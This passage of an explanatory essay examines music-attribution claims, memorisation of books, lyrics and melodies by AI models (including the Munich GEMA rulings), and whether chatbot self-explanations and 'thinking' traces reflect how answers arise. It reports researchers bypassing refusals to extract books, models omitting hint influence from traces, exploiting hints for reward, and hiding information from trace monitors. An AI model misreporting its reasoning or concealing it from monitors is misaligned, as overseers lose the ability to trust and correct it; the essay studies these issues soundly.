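The new method did well on all three collections, which is good evidence that researchers can estimate the influence of large groups of images without retraining. But the earlier method, which Sony's music team had adapted, did little better than chance and worse than a plain similarity search. It had beaten similarity search in the tests by Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues, so its performance seems to depend heavily on the model and the test. A simple coding mistake is unlikely to explain the poor result, because Choi, who led the music study, reviewed the code for the earlier method. These results don't show how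 well either method works on music.

Serrà and colleagues also found that almost no two methods shared more than 35% of their top picks. Three months after the Nikkei story, they published these results and concluded that attribution methods were not yet reliable enough for real-world use. Anyone who had read only the February coverage would have thought Sony could already calculate the Beatles' share.

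### Companies that sell music attribution

Several start-ups offer percentages of credit. Musical AI promises "precise percentage breakdowns" of the music behind an output. Water & Music's *How music AI attribution actually works* lists it with Sureel and Soundverse among the companies that promise to track influence within the model itself. A program can give the same track exactly 31.4% every time without measuring its influence. To show that its figures do measure influence, a company would need to publish tests against retrained models or models to which it had added known tracks.

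Sureel has offered more than one kind of attribution. Its product page about images described a "decoupled" option that could work with a customer's own AI model. Sureel first encodes the training images, and then needs only the prompt and the generated picture to provide "percentage-wise attribution to all creators". The page doesn't mention removing images or retraining the model. If the percentages come from comparing encodings, they have the same weakness as Stable Attribution's results, even when the encodings come from the model that made the picture.

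For music, Sureel also has a system that developers build into a model's training. A patent describes numerical "attribution vectors", learned during training, that help determine a percentage for each training example. STIM, the Swedish society that collects royalties for songwriters, chose Sureel's technology for a licence that lets AI companies train on its members' music. Because the software runs during training, it can record information that is hard to recover later, but it still has to estimate what the model would have produced without a given song.

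On 10 June, Warner Music Group (2026) announced an agreement to buy Sureel. According to the press release, Sureel creates "AI DNA" for every work by breaking it into parts and "tracing how AI models use those elements". Zinstrel, in *With Sureel, Warner Completes Its AI Music Stack*, notes that the announcement doesn't explain how money would reach rights holders or whether the system would cover artists who are not with Warner. Warner would also have an interest in the results of a measuring tool it owns, which is a good reason to let outsiders test the tool.

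Interspace Music's *IMPEL and Sureel AI Launch AI Attribution Sandbox* (2026) describes a project, announced in July, that lets independent publishers test Sureel's tools. IMPEL, which licenses music for these publishers, wants to know whether the tools can help rights holders get fair value. Publishers could find the resulting payments fair without learning whether the percentages are accurate.

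### Paying people without measuring influence

A payment rule can be fair even if it doesn't measure influence. For example, waiters who split tips by hours worked don't claim to know who earned each tip. According to Water & Music, LANDR, Source Audio and Lemonaide similarly divide money by how much each person contributed to the training data. A musician who supplied 100 of 1,000 tracks would get a tenth of the money, and she could check her share by counting the tracks.

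Legal scholars have suggested similar arrangements for whole industries. Han and colleagues cite proposals for a general payment for training on copyrighted works, and for a lump sum based on the AI company's revenue. Such payments fit the way models learn. A European Parliament briefing on copyright (2025) describes the relationship between an output and the training data as "not directly traceable", because each output results from the data's cumulative influence.

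The usual objection to simple rules is that they reward quantity. Someone who uploads 900 throwaway recordings would earn nine times as much as someone who contributes 100 good ones. *Computational Copyright* (2023) argues that one-off licence fees don't give musicians a lasting income. It proposes a royalty system modelled on YouTube's Content ID, with payments based on the training music that causally influenced each output.

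But even a perfect measure of influence can lead to payments that seem unfair. If ten photographers each took one of the lighthouse pictures, they would be paid nothing under a leave-one-out test, but equal amounts if payment were based on the number of pictures. People who prefer to pay for influence therefore still have to decide how to share the credit for a joint effect.

Whether a mistaken measurement matters depends on what the company has promised. Errors in estimating influence make no difference if a contract divides money by number of tracks. But if the company has promised to pay in proportion to influence, paying by similarity score doesn't fulfil that promise, even if the amounts look reasonable. ProRata's publishers may be happy to share revenue according to matching claims, with extra credit for breaking a story, without accepting that the same figures show what shaped the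 answer.

The stakes would be higher if influence determined who gets paid at all. Han and colleagues report that authors' societies in the EU have proposed paying authors whose works were used and influenced an output, but that nobody has specified how to establish that influence. Under such a rule, an artist whose work fell just below the cut-off for influence would get nothing.

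## What companies say models store and copy

When AI companies defend their use of copyrighted material, they tend to say that models learn as people do, keep only patterns and hold no copies. These claims are roughly right for most outputs but wrong for some. Researchers have recovered nearly complete novels from commercial chatbots.

### What the companies have said

OpenAI states in *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, a help page updated in April 2025, that its models "do not store or retain copies of the data they are trained on". It compares ChatGPT to a teacher who can explain ideas after long study "without memorizing or reproducing the original materials verbatim". The company made the same comparison in an earlier statement, *Our approach to data and AI* (2024), and called its models "learning machines, not databases". But in that statement it also conceded that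 a model may on rare occasions repeat "expressive content", most likely content that appears often in the training data. The help page has no such concession about creative works.

Google told the US Copyright Office in 2023 that a model contains no copy of its training data. Mikey Shulman, chief executive of the music generator Suno, made a similar argument after record companies sued. According to CMU, the website of Complete Music Update, he denied that Suno was a "mere parrot". He wrote that Suno relies on "a similar process to one humans have used forever", in which it picks up the conventions of music and then composes something new.

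"No copies" could mean that the model contains no text, image or audio files from its training data, which is true. It could also mean that the model can't reproduce a work without looking it up, which is a claim about memorisation. OpenAI's help page moves from the first meaning to the second when it says that a model improves "not by storing the training sentences, but by updating its internal parameters". But a model memorises a sentence by updating its parameters, so this description of training doesn't show that nothing has been stored.

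### How a model memorises

If a song's lyrics appear on hundreds of websites, training adjusts the model's parameters towards the same words hundreds of times, and the model may end up giving the correct next word a probability close to 1 at every step. It can then reproduce the lyrics from its parameters for anyone who asks.

A model can memorize unusual strings after far fewer appearances. It can predict the end of a common phrase from the rest of its training text, but no general pattern predicts a particular phone number, so the model can reduce its training penalty only by learning the number itself. In 2021, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues got GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to reproduce some sequences that appeared in just one training document. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2023), by Carlini and co-authors, reports that larger models reproduced more of their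 training text and that text with more duplicates was easier to recover.

The standard test for memorization takes 100 tokens of known training text, gives the model the first 50 and checks whether it continues with the other 50 word for word. Passing becomes harder as the required passage gets longer. If the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.99 and the software samples from the model's probabilities, the chance of getting 50 tokens in a row right is about 61%, but for 1,000 tokens it is about 0.004%. A failed test is therefore weak evidence that a text is absent from the model. The test also works badly on chatbots, which tend to answer a message rather than continue it.

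### Copies and collages from image generators

Two studies from 2023 measured copying in Stable Diffusion, with different denominators. In *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, Somepalli, Singla and colleagues generated pictures from 9,000 captions in the training data and looked for matches among 12 million training images, using embeddings designed to detect copies. About 1.9% of the pictures scored above their threshold for copying. The true rate could well have been higher, because they searched less than 1% of the training images. But users who write their own prompts may get fewer copies than researchers who use captions from the training data.

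Carlini, Hayes and colleagues, in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, started instead from the 350,000 training images with the most duplicates. They generated 500 pictures from each image's caption, 175 million in all. When a caption kept producing nearly the same picture from different starting noise, they compared that picture with the training image. They found 109 near-copies, or about 0.03% of the images they tried. Most of the copied images appeared at least 100 times in the training data. With Imagen, a Google model, the team also recovered three of the 500 most unusual images they tried, although each appeared only once.

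These results refute the claim that image generators can't reproduce a work, but they don't show that every output is a collage. Three artists who sued Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt in January 2023 called Stable Diffusion a "21st-century collage tool" and alleged that it contained compressed copies of its training images. FlowingData relied on much the same account of how generators work when it described Stable Attribution.

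The file for an early version of Stable Diffusion takes up about four gigabytes, and the model's training data contained about 2.3 billion images, which leaves less than two bytes per image. Two bytes can't hold a recognisable picture, so the file can't contain compressed copies of every image. The calculation doesn't rule out copies of some images, because it gives only an average, and training can devote far more of a model's capacity to an image that appears hundreds of times.

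"Collage" describes a few outputs fairly well. Somepalli and colleagues found pictures in which the generator had reproduced a background or an object from a training image and combined it with something new, but it had not cut that part out of a file. For the other 98% or so of the pictures, they found no training image similar enough to count as a source of copied parts.

### Recovering books from chatbots

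Language models can memorise much longer works. Cooper and colleagues found in 2025 that Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model with publicly available parameters, could reproduce all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* almost word for word from a short opening. The researchers had full control over how the software chose each token. Commercial chatbots give outsiders much less control, and their makers add safeguards against copying.

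*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. The researchers gave each model only a sentence or two from the start of a book, asked it to continue, then kept asking for more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers had to bypass their safeguards. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied without a bypass.

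To measure the result, software finds every run of words that the output and the book share in the same order. It joins runs separated by small differences and discards the short ones, in two rounds, until only passages with at least 100 matching words remain. The score is

near-verbatim recall = matching words in the remaining passages / words in the book

Suppose a story has 2,000 words. The output matches 60 words in a row, gets one wrong, matches the next 70, and matches another 50 much later. The software joins the first two runs into a passage with 130 matching words and discards the run of 50 as too short. The recall is 130/2,000, or 6.5%. This strict rule misses some copying, but the matches it keeps are very unlikely to be coincidence.

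The table gives the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage, in words | Cost of the continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

The researchers used different settings for each model, so the scores shouldn't be read as a ranking. GPT-4.1's low score is also weak evidence of what the model had memorised, since it refused to continue after the first chapter. Ahmed and colleagues stress that such a refusal doesn't mean the rest of the book is missing from the model. A safeguard can stop a model from printing a text without removing the text from its parameters, so a company that has tested only its safeguards can't say what the model has stored.

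Harry Potter was an unusually easy case. The researchers tried 13 books, mostly ones that Llama was known to have memorised, and most attempts recovered 10% or less. They got more than 94% of four books from Claude, including George Orwell's *1984*. But they failed to extract one romance novel, *The Duchess War*, from any of the four models. They also tried a novel published in July 2025, after the models' training data ended, and as expected none of the models could continue it. The experiment shows that commercial models can hold long works, but not how many they hold. All four models are more than a year old, and newer ones may reproduce more or less text.

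Some of the text that didn't count as copying still drew heavily on the books. GPT-4.1's recall for *A Game of Thrones* was zero, yet it wrote a scene with the same characters and the same pale figures emerging from the trees. It would be wrong to call this scene a copy or to call it independent of the novel.

### The Munich ruling on song lyrics

It took hundreds of requests to get most of a novel out of Claude, but the German music rights society GEMA got song lyrics from ChatGPT with much less effort. GEMA sued OpenAI over nine German songs, including Kristina Bach's "Atemlos" and Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken". According to the judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), GEMA's lawyers asked simple questions, such as what a song's lyrics were or how its chorus went. ChatGPT answered with somewhat altered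 versions of the lyrics.

According to Chambers's summary, OpenAI argued in its defence that its models do not store specific texts but reflect statistical patterns. On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court I ruled that GPT-4 and GPT-4o had memorised song lyrics. According to PwC's *LG München*, the judges compared the outputs with the lyrics in the training data and ruled out a chance match because the texts were too long and complex.

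This test was well designed in two respects. The lyrics were known to be in the training data, whereas Ahmed and colleagues had to infer that their books were. ChatGPT also answered without searching the web, so it couldn't have looked the lyrics up. However, some chats used customised versions of the chatbot, with an instruction that described it as an expert that knew all lyrics and could reproduce them in full. This may have made copying more likely. GEMA's lawyers also used the ordinary chatbot with GPT-4, so the instruction can't explain all of the copying.

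The finding covers nine songs, most of them very well known in Germany. It refutes the claim that the models keep only general patterns, but it can't show how often ChatGPT repeats protected text in everyday use. OpenAI's appeal was pending when Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* described the case.

### Suno's lyrics and melodies

In April 2025, CMU reported that Suno was producing the lyrics of well-known songs, including the Eagles' "Take It Easy". Chris Novembrino, a music teacher in New Mexico, and one of his students had found the examples by trial and error, without programming expertise. They got existing lyrics only from ReMi, a lyric-writing model that Suno had released in late 2024, and not from Suno's older lyric tool.

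CMU's own reporters then asked ReMi for a 1980s Australian pop song about paying dues to the native people, in the style of Midnight Oil and titled "Beds Are Burning". Suno returned the band's full lyrics, including the names of two remote Aboriginal communities, with music that sounded nothing like the original. The prompt clearly identified the song, so this wasn't an accident that might happen to any user. But ReMi supplied all the distinctive lines, none of which were in the prompt.

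Shulman assured readers that Suno had "myriad controls in place" against copying, including a ban on describing an artist in requests for music. The ban may have worked for music, but ReMi, the lyric tool Suno released later, accepted a request that named both the band and the song. An assurance about a product can become false when the company adds another model to it. RightsTech's *Ivors Academy slams Suno over lyrics-regurgitation claims* (2025) reports that the Ivors Academy, which represents songwriters, called on Suno to remove ReMi.

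GEMA also sued Suno, over melodies rather than lyrics. Suno argued that its parameters reflect only generalised statistical patterns, according to Bristows' *GEMA v Suno*. On 31 July 2026, the same Munich court found that versions 3.5 and 4 had memorised six works, including "Rasputin", "Forever Young" and the chorus of "Mambo No. 5".

The evidence was less straightforward than in the lyrics case. The judgment, LG München I (2026), records that GEMA's side entered each song's original words, its title and a musical style, but nothing about melody, harmony or rhythm. They entered the same prompt 176 times for "Atemlos" and 124 times for "Big in Japan", and Suno makes two recordings per prompt. GEMA said it chose the most striking recording of each song for the trial. This can show that a model is able to reproduce a melody, but not that it usually does. However, four prompts were enough for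 "Mambo No. 5". A useful comparison would be to enter the words of songs that Suno had never trained on and measure how close its melodies came to the real ones.

### Whether parameters can be a copy

Courts disagree about whether a memorised work counts as a copy while inside the model. In the OpenAI case, the Munich judges held that memorised lyrics do, because they can be retrieved, even though the model stores them as probability values. In the Suno case, they compared the model to a JPEG picture or an MP3 recording, according to *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) in The Freelance, the newsletter of a journalists' union branch that campaigns for authors' rights. The newsletter adds that this directly contradicts a British ruling in Getty's case against Stability AI.

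The JPEG comparison is a good answer to the argument that a model contains only numbers. A JPEG file also contains only numbers, but people call it a copy of a picture, and software can rebuild an approximation of the picture from it. However, the comparison works only for training items that can be recovered from the model, and most can't be. A JPEG file also exists to store one picture, while a model's parameters are used for every output.

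The EU's Court of Justice may leave the question open for now. In the first case about generative AI to reach it, a Hungarian publisher accuses Google of using its articles to train Gemini. The Advocate General, who advises the judges, recommended on 3 November 2026 that they decline to answer the questions about training. One reason was the lack of evidence that Google trained on these articles, according to CJEU's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). Szpunar discusses training anyway in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), but warns that some of his views on it are provisional.

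Evidence of copying has already mattered in US courts. Ahmed and colleagues note that two courts accepted training as fair use, a defence to copyright infringement, in cases where the writers who sued hadn't shown that the models could reproduce substantial parts of their books.

### Whether models learn as people do

Even if the comparison with a human learner were accurate, it wouldn't rule out copying, because people memorise too. A teacher who has sung "Atemlos" a hundred times can probably write out the words, and what she writes is a copy however she learned them.

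The comparison to a teacher also goes beyond the evidence OpenAI offers. The company describes a procedure that adjusts parameters to predict the next word. We can't tell from the procedure alone whether it resembles what happens in a teacher's brain. The scale is certainly different. OpenAI says it trains language models on trillions of words, and someone who read 300 words a minute for eight hours a day would need about 19,000 years to read one trillion.

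OpenAI's 2024 statement was closer to the truth than its 2025 help page, because it said that models sometimes repeat their training data and described when this is most likely. But it called such repetition "rare" without giving a number. A useful figure would be the share of ordinary answers that contain, say, 50 consecutive words from the training data, excluding quotations the user supplied. Outsiders can't calculate this for ChatGPT, but OpenAI has both the answers and the training data.

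## Chatbots' explanations of themselves and their displayed reasoning

When a user asks a chatbot why it gave an answer, it writes a reason, known as a self-explanation. Many products also display a reasoning trace, which is text that the model generates before its final answer, often labeled something like "thinking". The model generates both one token at a time, like all its other text, so neither is necessarily a record of how it reached the answer. The trace may have contributed to the answer because it comes first, but a self-explanation can't have, since the model writes it afterward.

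### Asking a chatbot why

Sarkar stresses that a chatbot's self-explanation is a new run of text generation. The process therefore doesn't look up the training data, parameters or internal activity behind the original answer. If a user asks why a chatbot gave the Eiffel Tower's height as 330 metres, it might reply "I relied on the official height" because that's the kind of thing people write when asked where they got a number.

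Asking for the answer and the explanation in a single message may change the answer, perhaps for the better, but the explanation still has no fixed connection to the computation that produced the answer. Sarkar calls such explanations "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they seem to explain. He avoids the word "rationalisation" because it suggests that the model looked back at its reasons.

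His argument depends on the model having no access to information about the earlier computation, which isn't certain. Chatbot software usually keeps intermediate results from earlier in a conversation, and the model uses them when it continues. These results could contain some information about how the model produced its answer. But ordinary training doesn't check a model's explanations against its internal activity, so the model may never have learned to report that information. The paper's title says that language models "cannot" explain themselves, but the argument shows only that they aren't guaranteed to be able to.

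People have relied on such replies with serious consequences. In 2023, New York lawyers submitted a brief that cited court cases ChatGPT had invented. Sarkar points out that one of the lawyers had tried to check a case by asking ChatGPT whether it was real. ChatGPT replied that it was, that it could be found in legal databases such as Westlaw and LexisNexis, and that the other cases were real too. This reply was more text from the model that had invented the cases, though it sounded like information about where they came from. A search of either database would have exposed the error, which the firm later called a "good faith mistake".

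Sarkar suggests that a chatbot asked to explain its answer should give a disclaimer, then arguments for and against the answer. He also calls links to web sources true explanations, because they rely on something outside the model. That is too generous, since the experiments on citations showed that a model can cite a page it didn't need for its answer.

### How Claude described adding 36 and 59

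Researchers can catch a wrong self-explanation if they have independent evidence of what the model did. Anthropic had such evidence for 36 + 59, the sum that Ai2's researchers later looked up in their training data. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) mapped the internal activity of Claude Haiku 3.5 as it added the two numbers, and found parallel paths. One estimated the total and another worked out its last digit. A total that is about 92 and ends in 5 must be 95.

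When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9, write down the 5, carry the 1, then add the tens. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that this account left out the model's shortcuts, which included something like a lookup table for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60.

The school method is correct, so a user who checked the explanation would find nothing wrong with it. The model probably learned to describe addition from the many descriptions by people in its training text. That text did not describe the paths that training was creating inside the model.

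One sum in one small model is enough to show that a model can do a task correctly and describe its own method incorrectly, so a right answer isn't evidence for the explanation that comes with it. This one case can't show how often self-explanations are wrong.

### Concepts planted inside a model

Some later evidence is more favourable to self-explanations. In October 2025, Anthropic published *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a study of whether Claude models can report on their internal states. Talking to a model can't settle this, because an accurate report and an invented one may read the same. Josh Batson, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, similarly said in Scientific American that no conversation with the model could establish whether it was conscious, because the underlying system generates the assistant's words as it would any character's.

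The researchers therefore took a pattern of internal activity that represents a known concept, added it to a model's activity and asked the model about its state. Since they had chosen the concept, they could tell whether the reply was right. Transformer's *Claude can identify its ‘intrusive thoughts’* gives "betrayal" as an example of an injected concept and quotes Claude describing "something that feels like an intrusive thought".

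The paper's summary claims that models can notice and identify injected concepts "in certain scenarios". According to Axios' *Anthropic says its Claude models show signs of introspection* (2025), Anthropic made a broader claim to the public, that its most advanced systems were learning to reflect on and express "how they actually think".

The experiment is good evidence that models have some access to their internal states, which counts against the strongest version of Sarkar's claim. But detecting a planted concept is much easier than explaining an answer, and the experiment doesn't show that a model can trace an answer back through the computation that produced it. An ordinary user also has no planted concept to check the reply against.

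### Where the text labelled "thinking" comes from

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a trace before it answers. Much of this training uses reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, a program rewards it when the final answer is right, and the kinds of trace that tend to lead to right answers become more likely. This reward doesn't depend on whether the trace accurately describes what happened inside the model.

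The model's trace becomes part of its input as it generates text, which can improve the answer. Barez and colleagues give the example of finding the perimeter of a right-angled triangle with short sides of 5 and 12 centimetres. A model may first calculate that the long side is 13, write that down and then add the three sides to get 30. Having the 13 in its input helps the model much as scratch paper helps a student.

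But the written steps don't always lead to the answer. A model might write that the long side is 16 and then use 13 in the addition without comment. Using 16 would give 33, so the model must have got the right length some other way. Barez and colleagues call this silent error correction. In other cases, a model seems to recognise a problem or take a shortcut, but the trace contains a longer derivation that the model may not have needed.

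Users of the most popular products often don't see the reasoning trace itself. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what appears to be a summary, according to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026). *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) notes that products such as ChatGPT often hide the intermediate steps, which leaves users without established ways to inspect them.

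Summaries are useful because a full reasoning trace can be longer than most people would want to read. *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) mentions that a small version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 averages more than 15,000 tokens per trace on maths questions. However, the model may already have left an influence out of its trace, and the summary may also leave out something that the trace contained.

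The label "Thinking" is a good example of what McDermott called a wishful mnemonic. "Summary of text generated before the answer" would be accurate but unattractive. Anthropic introduced the feature in early 2025 as Claude's "extended thinking". Later that year, its researchers published a paper titled "Reasoning models don't always say what they think". Most users who see the label when they open the panel have probably never heard of the paper.

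Researchers, as well as customers, mistake traces for explanations. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers from April 2024 to June 2025 about chains of thought, another name for traces. It judged that 217 relied on the trace as an account of the model's computation, either in their main method or in an argument about safety. The proportion was higher in medicine (14 of 35 papers) and autonomous systems (14 of 37). GPT-4o will have made some mistakes, and researchers' habits may have changed since.

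Felder and colleagues write in their abstract that traces "offer insight into how models think", but later in the same paper they state that their software for displaying traces is designed without any assumption about whether a trace accurately reflects the model's underlying processes.

### Hints that models follow without mentioning

To test a trace, researchers can introduce a known influence on the model's answer and check whether the trace mentions it. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues wrote prompts in which the correct option for every example multiple-choice question was in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose B on a new question when it was wrong. Barez and colleagues report that accuracy fell by as much as 36% and that the models' step-by-step explanations never mentioned the pattern. The explanations instead gave detailed arguments for the wrong answer.

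Those were ordinary language models that researchers had prompted to reason step by step. Anthropic's 2025 study tested models trained to write traces. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes the six kinds of hint it used: an expert's opinion, a claim that the model had given a certain answer before, a visual pattern, an answer hidden in the question's metadata, an answer in the grading instructions, and an answer obtained without authorisation. The test has four steps:

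1. The model answers a multiple-choice question.
2. It gets the same question with a hint that points to a different option.
3. If it switches to that option, the researchers conclude that the hint influenced it.
4. They check whether the trace acknowledges the hint.

The score is

acknowledgement rate = switched answers whose trace acknowledges the hint / all switched answers

Overall, when Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet switched to the hinted option, its reasoning trace acknowledged the hint 25% of the time. The rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 39%. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that included it, so a lack of space is unlikely to explain the omissions. When reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints for reward, their traces acknowledged this less than 2% of the time.

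### One model, four scores

These percentages depend heavily on the test. Before Anthropic's study, *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) reported a similar experiment. In its main result, DeepSeek-R1 described the influence of a cue 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. Young later tested DeepSeek-R1 with hints modelled on Anthropic's and judged its reasoning traces in two ways.

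| Test of DeepSeek-R1 | Traces that acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 39% |
| Chua and Evans | 59% |
| Young, with Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | 74.8% |
| Young, with a keyword search and three AI judges for unclear cases | 94.8% |

Young suggests several reasons for the difference from Anthropic's result. His hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and his judge may have accepted a looser kind of acknowledgement. A company could accurately quote either 39% or 94.8%, so both figures are hard to interpret without a description of the test.

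Young tested 12 models with publicly available parameters on 498 questions, and the hints produced 10,276 switched answers. According to the Claude judge, acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size had little relation to the acknowledgement rate. The kind of hint mattered more, with rates of 79.4% for unauthorised information and 35.5% for a supposed earlier answer.

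Some of the switches may have been due to chance. Young compared one answer without the hint to one answer with it, and a model that was about equally likely to give either of two answers might have switched after any small change to the prompt. The hint would then have had little influence for the model to acknowledge.

Young also looked for words related to the hints, such as "professor", and found them in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that models recognise the influence and then systematically suppress it. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked the models to select an option, not to list what had influenced them. Users who see only the answer will usually not learn about the hint, and those who see a summary depend on the summary to include it.

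### Preferences in emails and profiles

Few users tell a chatbot what a Stanford professor thinks the answer is, but a chatbot may have access to their emails, notes and browsing history, and adjust its answers to the views it finds there. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reasoning traces mention this adjustment.

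One of their scenarios concerns a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The model also receives information suggesting that the user is liberal or conservative, either as a plain summary of the user's views or as raw material, such as emails, from which the model has to infer them. This information arrives either in the user's message or through a tool, as it would if the chatbot had looked it up. An AI judge then checks whether the trace states an intention to tailor the answer, rather than just mentioning the user's politics.

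All 15 models recorded such an intention less often when they had to infer the preference or when it came through a tool. The difference between user messages and tools ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B.

To measure how often the preference prevails without any record, Gema and colleagues use

unrecorded share = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those whose trace records the decision)

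If half the answers follow the preference and 60% of their traces record the decision, the unrecorded share is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20% of all answers. In every model, this share was higher when the preference came through a tool than when it came in the user's message. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the difference between the two by at most 7 percentage points.

This measure probably counts some answers that weren't tailored to the preference. Each question has two sides, and between 43% and 58% of the answers followed the preference, depending on how the model received it, so some could have matched by coincidence. But coincidence doesn't easily explain why every model's traces recorded less when the same text came through a tool. A user who finds nothing about her emails in the "thinking" panel therefore can't conclude that they made no difference.

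### What a missing hint proves

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object to calling a trace unfaithful just because it leaves out a hint. A short text can't list everything that affected a computation spread over billions of parameters, so the trace may be incomplete but accurate in what it includes.

A newspaper article about a case may lead a juror to pay more attention to certain evidence, and she may then base her verdict on that evidence. If she explained her verdict by describing the evidence, her account would be true but would leave out the article. Similarly, a professor's opinion could lead a model to write arguments for option C, and those arguments could then lead it to choose C.

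Zaman and Srivastava found signs of this in three small models. At least 80% of the traces failed the usual hint test. The researchers replaced each failed trace with three dots and had the model answer again. More than 20% of the answers changed in many settings, and 60% changed in one, so those traces had affected the answers even though they didn't mention the hint. A further analysis found that part of a hint's effect on the answer passed through the trace.

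They also generated 128 traces per question to see whether any would eventually mention the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one model had a close to 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 traces, while the other two models stayed below 50%. Extra attempts made little difference when the hints were in metadata or visual marks.

The 90% is less reassuring than it sounds because a chatbot normally shows one trace. If each trace had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 traces would mention it about 89% of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁶), but a user who saw one trace would learn about the hint only about one time in eight.

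Zaman and Srivastava make a good case against dismissing traces as made-up stories, and they don't claim that all traces are faithful. Their defence is less useful to a company that presents a trace as the reason for an answer. If a model recommends a medicine because the user's message mentioned a brand, the user needs to know that, even if the medical arguments in the trace also influenced the recommendation.

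### Tasks that a model can't do without a trace

Hints are also an unusually hard test, because a model can copy "C" from a prompt without writing out any steps. But a model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so if a long calculation needs more steps than that allows, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. If it can solve the problem only with a trace, the trace must carry some of the information that led to the answer.

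Engineers can test whether a model relies on its displayed reasoning by deleting the reasoning or changing a number in it. If the model still gives the right answer, it didn't need that part. If the answer changes to match the new number, the model probably used that step.

This is the best argument for reading traces, particularly for monitoring AI systems for complicated misbehaviour. Young cites Baker and colleagues for a related view, that a trace can be useful for monitoring without exactly matching the computation. Monitors mainly need the trace to show the behaviour they are looking for.

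Even a necessary trace can mislead a reader. Young also cites work by Roger and Greenblatt showing that models can encode information in a trace in ways that people don't notice. Newer models can also do more reasoning without writing it down, so the argument that the trace is necessary applies to fewer tasks than it used to.

### How displayed "thinking" affects trust

An experiment with 234 people shows that a display of "thinking" can increase trust even if it has no connection to the answer. In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) asked participants to tell a chatbot about a habit they wanted to change and a situation that had upset them. Some saw only the chatbot's advice, while others first saw five seconds of "thinking" that stressed either emotional support or expertise.

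GPT-4o wrote the thinking text from one prompt and the advice from another, which was the same for all participants. One participant felt guilty about not spending enough time with their parents. In the thinking text, this participant was promised guidance "relying on evidence-based strategies and insights from psychological studies". The advice was to set aside regular time each week for calls or visits.

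People who saw the expert version gave the chatbot 71.6 out of 100 for understanding and trust, while those who saw no thinking gave it 61.7. The supportive version raised the score for emotional responsiveness from 35.2 to 49.1 and the rating for warmth from 4.0 to 4.7 out of 7. Ratings of competence did not clearly differ. One participant said the display "affirmed that its information was based on what it considered reliable sources", but the only basis for this was a prompt telling GPT-4o to stress reliable knowledge.

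The wait may have contributed to the higher scores, since the group without visible thinking didn't see the five-second display and some participants took the pause as a sign of care. But the wait can't explain why the two kinds of text had different effects. Some participants called the supportive version fake or patronising.

### Whether traces help people judge answers

More trust would be welcome if people placed it in the right answers. Palod and colleagues tested this with five groups of 25 people who had finished high school. The researchers used university entrance problems in maths, physics and chemistry that were too hard for most participants. Each participant judged eight AI answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

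| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Answer and full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Answer and summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Answer and arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

The table doesn't support the claim in the paper's abstract that traces make people accept more answers whether or not the answers are correct. Compared with people who saw only the answer, those who saw the full trace accepted more right answers and almost exactly the same share of wrong ones. The full-trace group also judged answers as accurately as people who saw arguments for and against, the format that the researchers recommend and that Sarkar had suggested two years earlier.

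People accepted wrong answers least often with that format. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a gap of seven percentage points could easily be chance. The evidence that one-sided arguments mislead people is just as weak, since they raised acceptance of wrong answers by only four points.

Participants also judged whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They said yes most often for the one-sided arguments (83%), compared with 56.5% for the full traces. DeepSeek-R1 had produced both the answers and the traces, but a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written the arguments afterwards, so the arguments had played no part in producing the answers.

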